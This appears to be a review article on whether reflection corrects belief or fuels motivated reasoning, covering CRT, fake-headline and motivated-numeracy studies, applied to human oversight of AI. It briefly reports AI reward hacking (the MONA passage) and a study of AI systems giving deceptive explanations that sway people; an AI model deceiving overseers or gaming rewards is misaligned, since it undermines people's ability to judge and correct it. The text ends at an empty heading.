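# Lazy versus motivated reasoning: when reflection corrects belief

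## Two accounts of what reflection does to belief

Reflection is deliberate, effortful thinking that can confirm or replace a first impression. Psychologists disagree about its effect on belief. Some hold that people believe false things mainly because they think too little, and that thinking more would make their beliefs more accurate. Others hold that people reason to defend what they want to believe, so the best reasoners can end up disagreeing the most. Much of the evidence for both views comes from experiments with politically divisive claims in the United States.

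The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers would like an AI system to do what a chosen person would approve of after thinking the matter over. Asking for as much reflection as possible is sensible if reflection makes people more accurate, but asking for more could do harm if it mainly makes them better advocates for their own side.

### Approval after reflection

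Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out the idea in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the reference website Arbital. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer. More generally, an overseer is the person or AI system whose approval or disapproval of an AI system's conduct guides that system. Hugh may work alone at first. Later, Arthur could advise him while he rates, or could itself oversee a more powerful successor.

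Immediate approval is an overseer's judgment at first sight, while reflective approval is the judgment the same overseer would reach after careful thought, perhaps with more evidence and some help. Christiano wants reflective approval. Most of the ratings are hypothetical, because the agent, Arthur, predicts how the overseer, Hugh, would grade billions of small decisions. The imagined Hugh can therefore have hours to think, powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

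Christiano uses an example in a companion essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, to explain why predicting Hugh's opinion should lead Arthur to good actions. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and an AI system must choose a box. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the system knows. If he thinks for at least as long as the system does, with at least as much evidence, then predicting his judgment is as good as predicting where the diamond is.

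The example assumes that the overseer is trying to find out where the diamond is. If he wants it to be in box A and spends his hours collecting reasons for box A, his considered opinion is still a poor guide to where it is, even though he has met both of Christiano's conditions, time and evidence.

Christiano worries about long reflection for a different reason, which is that very long thought might change the overseer's priorities or convince him that he is living in a simulation. He suggests limiting reflection to something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. That limits how far the overseer's values can drift, but a person can talk himself into a conclusion he likes in much less time. Christiano also leaves open whether limited reflection, such as a week of work with AI assistants, would inform the overseer well enough.

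Some current research still uses approval. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method meant to address multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score through a series of steps its designers did not intend. MONA optimizes actions one step at a time, based on a human's sense of whether they are good.

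### Intuitive and deliberate thinking

Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, effortless thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with two tasks. Recognizing your mathematics teacher as she enters the classroom takes no effort. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes attention, motivation and a rule learned beforehand, and no answer springs to mind.

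Some problems bring a wrong answer to mind. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick combined this problem with two others to make the cognitive reflection test (CRT), in which each problem has a tempting first answer that is wrong. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days, when did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice that the first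 answer needs checking.

Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Most of the errors were the tempting answers. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents found the problem easier. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. People did better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel with awkward prices, where no answer comes readily to mind and people are therefore more likely to calculate.

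The test is hard enough to distinguish between people. Among Frederick's 3,428 respondents, many of them students at selective universities, 33 percent solved none of the three problems and 17 percent solved all of them. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave the same problems to a more representative sample of 1,750 American adults, who scored an average of 0.65 out of 3. Only 13 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem.

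A CRT score is an imperfect measure of reflection, however. A person can fail because she did not stop to check or because she is weak at arithmetic, and psychologists dispute how much of the score reflects each. The score also compares different people, whereas an overseer who reflects moves from her own first opinion to a later one. A correlation can establish that reflective people hold more accurate beliefs, which is some reason to expect a given person to gain from more thought, but it does not establish that she would.

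### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of how wishes affect thinking. Kunda defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular conclusion. Kunda counts both as motivated reasoning, but in the later dispute the term usually means only reasoning with a directional goal, as it does here.

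On Kunda's account, both goals work through ordinary mental processes, affecting which memories a person retrieves, which rules she applies and how she weighs the evidence. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and may construct a theory about why people with her personality tend to succeed. Each step can look reasonable. She does not notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that she might have built a case for the opposite view if she had wanted to believe it. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows from earlier work.

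Wanting to believe something is not always enough, though. People try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. A skilled reasoner may find a justification where someone less able would have given up, but she may also see that the justification is a bad one. Kunda's account allows for both possibilities, and the two accounts of reflection differ over which prevails.

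Kunda points out that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better strategy available and recognize it as better. Someone who trusts a faulty method may, in trying to be accurate, apply it more thoroughly and do worse.

### The rival predictions

The first account, the lazy-reasoning account, holds that false beliefs persist mainly because people reflect too little. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) defends it as the "classical reasoning account". On this view, people avoid mental effort where they can. A false claim that suits their politics may seem right at first, as 10 cents does in the bat-and-ball problem, and many people never check it. Those who do check compare the claim with what they know about the world and often reject it. More reflective people should therefore be better at telling true claims from false ones, whether a claim is congenial (fitting their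 political side or existing opinion) or uncongenial (clashing with it).

This account is compatible with political bias. Kahan describes a version in which motivated reasoning is one of the errors of quick thinking, so reflection would reduce the bias along with the other errors.

Kahan himself argues for the opposite relation, starting from incentives. One citizen's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, because her vote and purchases are too small a share of the total. But it can greatly affect her standing with friends and colleagues if they treat it as a sign of loyalty. She may therefore be better off believing what her group believes than believing what is true. This pressure works without her awareness, so she isn't being cynical.

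People who rely on intuition can fit in by following the cues of those around them, but Kahan argues that deliberate thinkers should fit in even better. They can use complicated evidence to rebut counterarguments and work out which position on an unfamiliar technical question suits their side. They are also quicker to see what a piece of evidence means for their group's reputation, and so more likely to feel the pressure at all. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, compare such reasoning to the work of a lawyer, who argues for a conclusion chosen in advance, so greater ability produces a stronger case for the same conclusion.

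According to this stronger theory, known as Motivated System 2 reasoning, reflection increases motivated reasoning, so more reflective people are more polarized. Polarization here is the gap between what opposed groups conclude, usually from the same evidence.

| Question | Lazy-reasoning account | Motivated System 2 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between CRT score and belief in congenial false claims | Negative | Positive |
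| Polarization as reasoning skill rises | Falls | Rises |

False stories that flatter a partisan's own side are the better test of the two theories. Both theories predict that a reflective partisan will reject a false story that flatters the other side, because it is implausible and unwelcome. When the story flatters her own side, it is implausible but welcome, so the theories predict different responses.

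### Bias, skill and the gap between them

Discussions of motivated reasoning often conflate three claims: that people are biased toward their own side, that skill doesn't remove the bias, and that skill increases it. Only the third claim is specific to Motivated System 2 reasoning. Evidence that people favour their own side is compatible with either account, and a bias of the same size in skilled and unskilled people would count against both predictions about polarization in the table.

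A simple model makes the differences exact. Suppose people read some evidence and say what it shows. Let C be 1 when the correct answer is congenial and 0 when it is uncongenial, and let S measure reasoning skill from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Then write:

Probability of a correct answer = a + bC + cS + dCS

The gap between congenial and uncongenial cases is b + dS, where S is skill, scaled from 0 to 1. The least skilled people are biased toward their side if b is above zero. The bias persists among the most skilled if b + d is also above zero, but it grows with skill only if d is above zero. The term c is the effect of skill on accuracy when the truth is unwelcome.

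In an invented example, 50 in 100 of the least skilled people answer correctly when the answer suits them, and 40 when it does not. If the most skilled score 80 and 70, the bias is still 10 points, but skill has improved accuracy by 30 points in both cases. If they score 80 and 50, skill has widened the gap to 30 points, although skilled people are still more accurate even about unwelcome facts. If they score 80 and 30, skill has made people worse at accepting unwelcome facts.

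So the result in one row of the table can occur without the result in the other. Rising polarization requires only that d be positive, as it is when the figures are 80 and 50. A positive correlation between skill and belief in congenial falsehoods requires c to be negative, as it is when they are 80 and 30. The studies of false headlines bear most directly on c, while the well-known experiment on gun-control data tested d.

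For a single overseer judging an AI system whose failure would embarrass him, c matters more than d, assuming that what holds between people also holds for one person who thinks longer. If c is positive, further reflection should bring his verdict closer to the truth on average, even if he never loses his bias. With several overseers from opposed camps, d matters too, because a positive d means that the most capable of them will disagree the most about the same conduct.

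## Cognitive reflection and the detection of false headlines

Pennycook and Rand tested the rival predictions with made-up news stories that circulated around the 2016 US presidential election. The stories were plainly false, and many favored one party.

### The two headline studies

The first study, in January 2017, had 802 complete responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 30 headlines in the format of Facebook posts, with a picture and the name of the source. Fifteen were true and came from mainstream outlets, and fifteen were false and came from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each set contained five headlines that favoured Democrats, five that favoured Republicans and five with no political content. The false headlines included claims that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted authority to remove Trump and that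 Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night.

Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale and later took a seven-item CRT. Three items were reworded versions of Frederick's problems, and four needed little or no arithmetic. In one of those four, participants had to say what place they would be in after overtaking the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, but first is tempting. Participants also said whether they would choose Clinton or Trump if forced to, and Pennycook and Rand used this choice to decide which headlines were politically congenial to each participant.

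Truth discernment is the average rated accuracy of true headlines minus that of false ones. Its correlation with CRT score was .27, or .24 when Pennycook and Rand left out headlines that participants had seen before. The association remained after controlling for age, gender, education and conservatism. In the second study, in the summer of 2017, the correlation was .22. That study had 2,644 participants and used 24 political headlines, 11 of them new.

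The table gives the correlations between CRT score and rated accuracy, with "n.s." marking those that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Participants | Congenial false | Congenial true | Uncongenial false | Uncongenial true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −.25 | .13 | −.16 | −.03 (n.s.) |
| Study 1, Trump supporters | −.08 (n.s.) | .16 | −.12 | .15 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −.20 | .08 | −.21 | .04 (n.s.) |
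| Study 2, Trump supporters | −.14 | .04 (n.s.) | −.17 | −.01 (n.s.) |

The motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts positive numbers in the first column. All four are negative, although the one for Trump supporters in Study 1 is too small to be much evidence. More reflective people were generally less likely to believe false stories that favored their own side.

The more reflective participants were better at rejecting falsehoods they might have liked to believe, but the last column suggests that they were mostly no better at accepting uncongenial truths, which they might have preferred to reject. Only one of the four correlations in that column is clearly above zero. An overseer needs to do both. A correct report that his AI system has misbehaved, for example, is an uncongenial truth.

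Pennycook and Rand also found that participants told true from false better among congenial headlines than among uncongenial ones, by about a third of a standard deviation in Study 1 and about a fifth in Study 2. They take this as evidence against motivated reasoning in general. That conclusion is too strong, because their participants also tended to rate false headlines that favoured their own side as more accurate than false headlines that favoured the other. Someone who adds half a point to her accuracy rating of every congenial headline, true or false, is biased, but her discernment is unchanged. Still, whether a headline is true seems to affect belief more than which side it favours. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* reviews research finding that people are more likely to believe true news that challenges their politics than false news that supports them.

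### Checking a claim against background knowledge

After seeing these results, Pennycook and Rand looked for the mechanism by analysing each of the 44 political headlines from both studies. For each headline, they calculated the correlation between CRT score and rated accuracy separately for Clinton and Trump supporters, which gave 88 correlations. A different group of people had already rated how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 to 7, and which party it would favour. Pennycook and Rand used these ratings to test whether a headline's plausibility or its politics better predicted the correlation between CRT score and rated accuracy.

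More reflective people rated implausible headlines lower than others did, and plausible headlines higher. A headline's plausibility predicted this difference very well, with correlations of .80 among Clinton supporters and .82 among Trump supporters. Which party the headline favoured had no significant effect. This fits the lazy-reasoning account, in which reflective readers check a claim against what they already know.

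The evidence for this mechanism has some weaknesses. The relation remained strong among implausible headlines alone (.65), but among plausible ones it fell to .30 and was only marginally significant, perhaps because the set contained few highly plausible headlines. Politics also mattered slightly. In a second analysis, using individual ratings, the estimated effect of CRT score on belief among Trump supporters rose from −0.21 for the most pro-Democratic headlines to 0.06 for the most pro-Republican ones, as Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts. But it rose about four times as much between the least and most plausible headlines, from −0.58 to 0.55.

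A more serious difficulty is that most of the false headlines were implausible and most of the true ones plausible, so anyone who rejected whatever sounded odd would have scored well. Pennycook and Rand accept this and claim only that reflective people use plausibility when it is a good guide to the truth. In logic problems, where a conclusion's plausibility is a distraction, people with high CRT scores are less easily misled by it.

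Readers may have little except plausibility to go on when judging a false story written to sound ordinary. If the pattern in these data holds, more reflective readers would be slightly more inclined to believe the story, even with no political motive. Pennycook and Rand similarly argue that members of the public, however reflective, lack the training to assess climate science, so there is no reason to expect harder thinking to move them toward the scientists' conclusion.

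Knowledge and reflection seem to contribute differently to how people judge headlines. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus in March 2020. Among those who rated the headlines' accuracy, people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test believed fewer of the false headlines (a standardized coefficient of −0.15) but no more of the true ones (0.01). People who scored higher on a basic science quiz believed fewer false headlines and more true ones (−0.08 and 0.08).

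In this study, reflection was associated with doubting false claims, while accepting true ones was associated with prior knowledge. That limits how much reflection alone can improve discernment. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* reports that recent meta-analytic evidence suggests discernment could improve more if people accepted accurate news more often than if they rejected false news more often.

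### Slanted headlines and politicians' claims

A blatant fabrication leaves little room for motivated reasoning, because even a skilled partisan may be unable to make a respectable case for it. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a misleading and strongly slanted way. One stated that Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and that prosecutors had used them against him in court within two hours. He had made an admission about his former lawyer, but the headline omitted what it was.

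The study had 1,973 participants, 996 from Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, a survey supplier that matches its samples to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each participant saw ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines, half favouring each party. Ross and colleagues removed the sources so that participants could not dismiss a headline because they didn't recognise the website. About half the participants judged whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", and the rest said whether they would share it.

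More reflective people were no more inclined to accept slanted headlines that favoured their own side. Among Trump supporters, those with higher CRT scores accepted such headlines less, with a correlation of about −.2 in both samples. Among Clinton supporters the correlations were −.04 and −.10, neither distinguishable from zero. Ross and colleagues also measured how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones and from hyperpartisan ones, for each party's supporters and each party's headlines in both samples. Discernment rose with CRT score in all 16 comparisons, significantly in 15, with correlations from .08 to .42.

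One result does favour motivated reasoning. Among the 184 Trump supporters from Mechanical Turk who rated accuracy, more reflective people were less likely to accept true headlines that favoured Democrats (a correlation of −.21). The correlation was stronger for false headlines that favoured Democrats (−.50), so more reflective people were still better at telling true headlines from false ones. The correlation for true headlines was weak and not significant in the Lucid sample (−.07), and Pennycook and Rand's earlier studies found no similar pattern among Trump supporters. The result could be due to the headlines chosen or to a real difference between the parties, and Ross and colleagues did not design the study to distinguish these explanations.

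Claims by politicians are a further test, since politicians usually have some interest in sounding credible. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, asked 1,353 Argentines to judge 30 real statements by politicians, half of which the fact-checking organization Chequeado had found false. A journal had accepted their study plan before they collected the data. They measured how well people told true statements from false ones separately from how inclined people were to answer "false" regardless of the statement.

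People with higher CRT scores were more inclined to answer "false", but it is unclear whether they were better at telling true statements from false ones. A one-standard-deviation rise in CRT score improved discrimination by an estimated 0.016, with a 95 percent interval from −0.015 to 0.046. Perez Santangelo and Solovey put the probability that the effect was positive at 85 percent, short of the 95 percent they had required in advance. They also found some indication that reflective people were more biased toward their own side, but the probability of that effect, 92 percent, also fell below the threshold. Both effects were tiny compared with that of congeniality, or how well a statement suited a participant's politics. A one-standard-deviation rise in congeniality shifted the tendency to answer "true" by 0.66.

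Perez Santangelo and Solovey mistakenly used a three-item CRT instead of the planned six-item version. Participants, whose average age was 58, had at most 20 seconds for each statement, which is little time to reflect. Despite these problems, the result is a reason not to treat scepticism as accuracy, because an overseer who becomes more suspicious of every report may not have become better at identifying the false ones.

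### Lazy and biased in Hungary

*Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (Faragó, Krekó and Orosz, 2023) repeated the first headline study in Hungary, where the government's allies controlled much of the media. The 991 participants were representative of Hungarian adults who use the internet at least weekly. Some headlines favoured Viktor Orbán, the prime minister at the time, some favoured the opposition and some had no political content.

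The correlation between CRT score and truth discernment was .27, the same as in Pennycook and Rand's Study 1 in the United States. But the correlations between CRT score and belief in false headlines show that reflection helped opposition voters more than government voters.

| Voters | Pro-Orbán false | Anti-Orbán false | Non-political false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | −.02 | −.01 | −.18 |
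| Opposition | −.27 | −.09 | −.23 |

More reflective government voters were better at rejecting non-political falsehoods, such as the claim that anyone can develop telepathy, but no better at rejecting political ones. Faragó and colleagues write that analytic supporters of both camps rated political falsehoods as less accurate, but their table does not support this for government voters.

The political side a person supported also mattered in its own right. For political headlines, it was more closely related to discernment (.30) than CRT score was (.21). For non-political headlines, it was less closely related (.06, compared with .28 for CRT score). Faragó and colleagues conclude that both laziness and partisanship play a role.

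These results do not amount to Motivated System 2 reasoning, because reflective government voters were neither more willing than others to believe pro-Orbán falsehoods nor less willing to believe anti-Orbán ones. A simpler explanation may be that checking a political claim against background knowledge does not help when that knowledge comes from unreliable news. Faragó and colleagues point to years of disinformation in pro-government outlets, but they also suggest that government voters were less motivated to think critically. Their data do not show which explanation is right. If the problem is unreliable news, an overseer who learns about an AI system mostly from people with an interest in its success could likewise reflect for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

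### What a CRT score measures

The correlations in the headline studies are modest. A correlation of .27 means that CRT scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in truth discernment (.27 squared is .073). If both scores follow a bell curve, the more reflective of two people chosen at random will be the better judge of headlines about 59 times in 100. Pennycook and Rand correctly reply that correlations of .2 to .3 are medium to large by the standards of research on individual differences. Measurement error makes the association look weaker than it is, because an observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. With the reliability of .75 in Study 1, .27 becomes about .31, which is still far too weak to guarantee that a reflective person will judge well.

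It is also unclear how much of the association is due to reflection. Critics argue that the CRT mainly measures numerical skill or general intelligence. The distinction matters for improving an overseer's judgment, because an overseer can choose to think for longer but not to be more intelligent. Pennycook and Rand answer that CRT scores predict religious belief, moral judgments and other outcomes even after researchers control for numerical and cognitive ability. They concede that the test partly measures numerical ability, and that the headline studies cannot establish whether willingness or ability to reflect is responsible. Experiments that change how much people think are better evidence on this point, and Ross and colleagues cite work in which time pressure and a distracting task increased belief in false headlines.

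The non-numeric problems were meant to answer the criticism about arithmetic, but many people have now seen them, and the test has become less reliable. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 473 people the same type of four-item non-numeric test that Pennycook and Rand had used. Depending on the item, between 40 and 74 percent had seen it before. The test's reliability was .24, compared with .51 when it was new. By the formula above, that would roughly halve any correlation with another measure. Pennycook and Rand had cited an analysis of more than 2,500 people in which repeated exposure did not significantly weaken the CRT's predictive power, but the problems have become more familiar since then.

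Weatherhead and colleagues wrote four new problems, which far fewer people had seen than the older CRT problems, and compared participants' scores with their decisions in two written dilemmas, including one in which an online influencer warns against a drug that a doctor has prescribed. Each additional correct answer on the new test raised the odds that a participant would plan to consult high-quality sources by about 19 percent. The older test did not reliably predict any of the decisions examined. The link between reflection and better use of evidence therefore does not depend on the old problems, but the new test's reliability was only .54, and the study did not ask participants to judge false headlines. Recent failures to find an effect of CRT score also deserve some caution, since they may be due to participants' familiarity with the old problems.

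### Judging accuracy and deciding to share

Reflection predicts what people believe much better than what they say they would share. In Pennycook and Rand's two studies, CRT scores had correlations of .10 to .28 with discernment in judging accuracy and −.02 to .12 with discernment in sharing. Participants rated each headline's accuracy just before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them more careful.

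The study of COVID-19 headlines avoided this problem by asking one group whether headlines were accurate and another whether they would share them. Higher CRT scores went with better discernment in both groups, but the relation was significantly weaker for sharing. Reflective people were less willing to share false headlines (−0.18), but also less willing to share true ones (−0.13). Pennycook and colleagues argue that people deciding what to share often don't think about accuracy at all. For false headlines, 32.4 percent more people were willing to share them than rated them as accurate.

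Ross and colleagues also put the two questions to different people. In their data, CRT score predicted discernment in sharing among Clinton supporters in most comparisons, but hardly at all among Trump supporters. The groups were small, however, because Ross and colleagues excluded everyone who would never share political news.

In *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023) review 87 articles from 2016 to 2022 and conclude that analytical thinking protects people only when they use it to judge whether a claim is true. They add that a high score on a reflection test may therefore be a poor predictor of whether someone will believe or spread a false story, and that it is too early to dismiss motivated reasoning.

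Approving an AI system's action is in some ways more like sharing a headline than rating its accuracy, because the overseer may be thinking about deadlines, costs or his own reputation. Asking him what the system did before asking whether he approves would at least direct his reflection at the facts.

### False claims written by AI systems

Most of this research used falsehoods written by people. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* noted in 2026 that few studies had examined how people respond to AI-written news, especially false news.

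The plausibility mechanism suggests that false news written by a language model could be harder to detect, because the model can easily produce falsehoods that sound ordinary. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants recognized false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3, an early large language model, had written them than when people had, with scores of 0.89 against 0.92. The participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written and which people had written.

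In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether reflection protects people when an AI system gives reasons for a false claim. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. Some participants rated news headlines and others trivia. The verdict was deceptive about half the time, and for about half the participants it came with an explanation by GPT-3. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood would hold an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called it true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

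Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a bare verdict of "true" did. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were not reliably better protected. However, participants found an explanation less credible when its conclusion did not follow from its premises.

The failure to find an effect of reflection is weaker evidence than it may seem. Danry and colleagues used only three CRT problems, which is a noisy measure. They also selected the best of GPT-3's explanations, so participants saw better ones than the model usually produces. And at least one trivia answer was wrong. They counted "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. That error does not affect the participants who rated headlines.

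Even so, the result makes sense if reflection works by comparing a claim with background knowledge. A reader who asks whether the event is likely now has a bus tour and a list of cities to consider, and these details make the headline seem more plausible unless she knows something that contradicts them. An overseer who judges an AI system partly from its own explanations faces a similar problem. More thought may help him notice that an explanation is illogical, but he needs information from another source to discover that its premises are false.

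## Motivated numeracy: the original experiment and its replications

Readers can do little with a headline except ask whether it sounds right, but someone who is good with numbers can find an answer in a table of data that others miss. The best-known evidence for Motivated System 2 reasoning therefore comes from a data problem that Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave to 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill mainly when the easy answer threatens their political side, a finding psychologists call motivated numeracy. Most later attempts to reproduce it have failed, including one with a large random sample of Americans.

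### A table that misleads at first glance

YouGov, a polling company, ran the study online in April and May 2013. Participants read about a fictional experiment and had to say what it showed. In one version, medical researchers tested a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used the cream and others did not, and after two weeks the researchers counted how many in each group got better or worse.

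| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Were people who used the cream more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse?

Most people answer such questions with one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, see that 223 patients got better with the cream and 75 got worse, and conclude that it works. They ignore the patients who didn't use the cream, who might have recovered just as often. Others look only at the first column and see that 223 patients improved with the cream and 107 without it. But 298 patients used the cream and 128 did not, so the cream group would probably have more recoveries even if the cream did nothing.

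The right method is to compare rates. With the cream, 223 of 298 patients (74.8 percent) got better. Without it, 107 of 128 (83.6 percent) got better, so patients did better without the cream. Comparing ratios gives the same answer, since about three patients improved for each one who got worse with the cream, and about five without it.

Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which both shortcuts give the wrong answer, so people who use either shortcut will do worse than they would by guessing at random.

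The political version used the same four numbers. A city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban. Suppose crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban (75 of 298) and 16 percent of those without one (21 of 128), so the data favour the ban, even though bans seem at first glance to increase crime.

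Kahan and colleagues also made a second table for each version, with the same numbers but the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Each participant saw only one of the four tables. A liberal and a conservative who saw the same table faced the same arithmetic, so a difference between their answers must come from something other than its difficulty.

Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning both the ability to use quantitative information and the habit of using it carefully. The test included all three of Frederick's CRT problems, so it partly measured reflection. The average score was 3.7. Kahan and colleagues combined each participant's party and ideology into a single scale running from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican.

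### Selective effort

Kahan and colleagues wanted to see whether the gap between liberals and conservatives shrinks or grows as numeracy rises. They argued that it would grow if numerate people calculated only when the apparent answer was unwelcome. For example, a numerate liberal who believes that gun bans reduce crime sees the table in which bans seem, at first glance, to increase it. She doesn't like that answer, so she works out the rates and correctly concludes that the data support the ban. If the headings are swapped, bans seem at first glance to reduce crime, as she already believed, so she doesn't check. She then misses the correct answer, that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, even though she could have worked it out.

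A liberal who is bad with numbers has the same reasons to doubt an unwelcome answer and look again, but she is less likely to find the comparison that overturns it. Numeracy should therefore make people more accurate when the correct answer fits their politics and have little effect when it does not. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives should disagree the most about the same table.

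On this account, people read the data correctly when they feel threatened by them, and the bias comes from stopping early when the first answer is pleasant. The account also differs from the idea that partisans ignore the table and recite their side's position. If they did, less numerate people would do as well as anyone when the truth suited them, because reciting a position takes no arithmetic. Kahan and colleagues point out that less numerate people did much worse than more numerate people in that case.

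Kahan reported a similar pattern in a 2013 study that used the CRT and no arithmetic. Participants took the CRT, then judged whether it was a good measure of open-mindedness. Some first read that people who accept the evidence for climate change score higher on it, while others read that climate sceptics do. People rated the test more highly when they had read that their own side scored higher, and this tendency was stronger among those who had scored well themselves. Kahan's explanation is that reflective people were more likely to notice what the information implied about each side.

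That result concerns reflection more directly than the gun control result does. But few of the 2013 participants were highly reflective, judging by their low CRT scores. And unlike the gun control table, the question about the test had no correct answer, so it can't be used to measure whether skill made people more or less accurate.

### A wider gap without lower accuracy

Participants gave the wrong answer 59 percent of the time, as one would expect if most of them used a shortcut. In the more numerate half of the sample, 48 percent read the skin cream data correctly. Among the top tenth, who had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, 75 percent read the skin cream data correctly, but 57 percent did so with the gun control data.

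Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers about the skin cream but not about gun control. Kahan and colleagues used a regression model to compare partisans who saw the same gun control table. Among people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points (margin of error ±14) more likely to read the data correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people who answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points (±10). The gap was therefore 20 points (±16) wider among the more numerate.

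That model's coefficients imply the following chances of a correct answer. The last row is for a participant with average politics and averages the two skin cream versions.

| Participant and correct answer | Less numerate (3 of 9) | Highly numerate (7 of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, ban reduced crime (congenial) | 40% | 72% |
| Conservative, ban increased crime (congenial) | 63% | 86% |
| Liberal, ban increased crime (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% |
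| Conservative, ban reduced crime (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% |
| Skin cream (neutral) | 31% | 64% |

The percentage doesn't fall in any row. Highly numerate people were much better than others at recognizing congenial truths, but about equally bad at recognizing uncongenial ones. In the model that separates bias from skill, d is large here and c is close to zero. Kahan and colleagues estimate the improvement on uncongenial data at 11 points for liberals and 3 for conservatives, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

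Compared with the skin cream problem, uncongenial gun data lowered accuracy by about 31 points among highly numerate people but by only about 4 among the less numerate, since they had little accuracy to lose. The highly numerate still read the uncongenial data no worse than the less numerate did. The journalist Ezra Klein's popular summary of Kahan's findings is therefore half right: "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them" (quoted in Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*).

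The result would still be discouraging for an overseer. If he wanted an AI system to have behaved well, someone hired for his skill with data would read a table about it very well when it had, and hardly better than anyone else when it had not. However, Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become signs of loyalty to a group; Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for instance. An overseer's interest in a system may be personal rather than a matter of group loyalty, in which case the experiment is only indirect evidence about him.

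The sample also contained few highly numerate people. The top tenth of the 1,111 participants was about 111 people, so only about 28 of them, liberals and conservatives combined, saw each of the four tables. The regression also uses everyone else's answers, but an estimate of 20 points with a margin of error of 16 is compatible with a true effect as small as 4.

Kahan and colleagues were surprised that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it decreased crime. They suggest that many people of all political outlooks already expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, both political loyalties and existing beliefs about gun bans affected participants' answers, and the experiment cannot easily separate the two.

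### Motivation to reason

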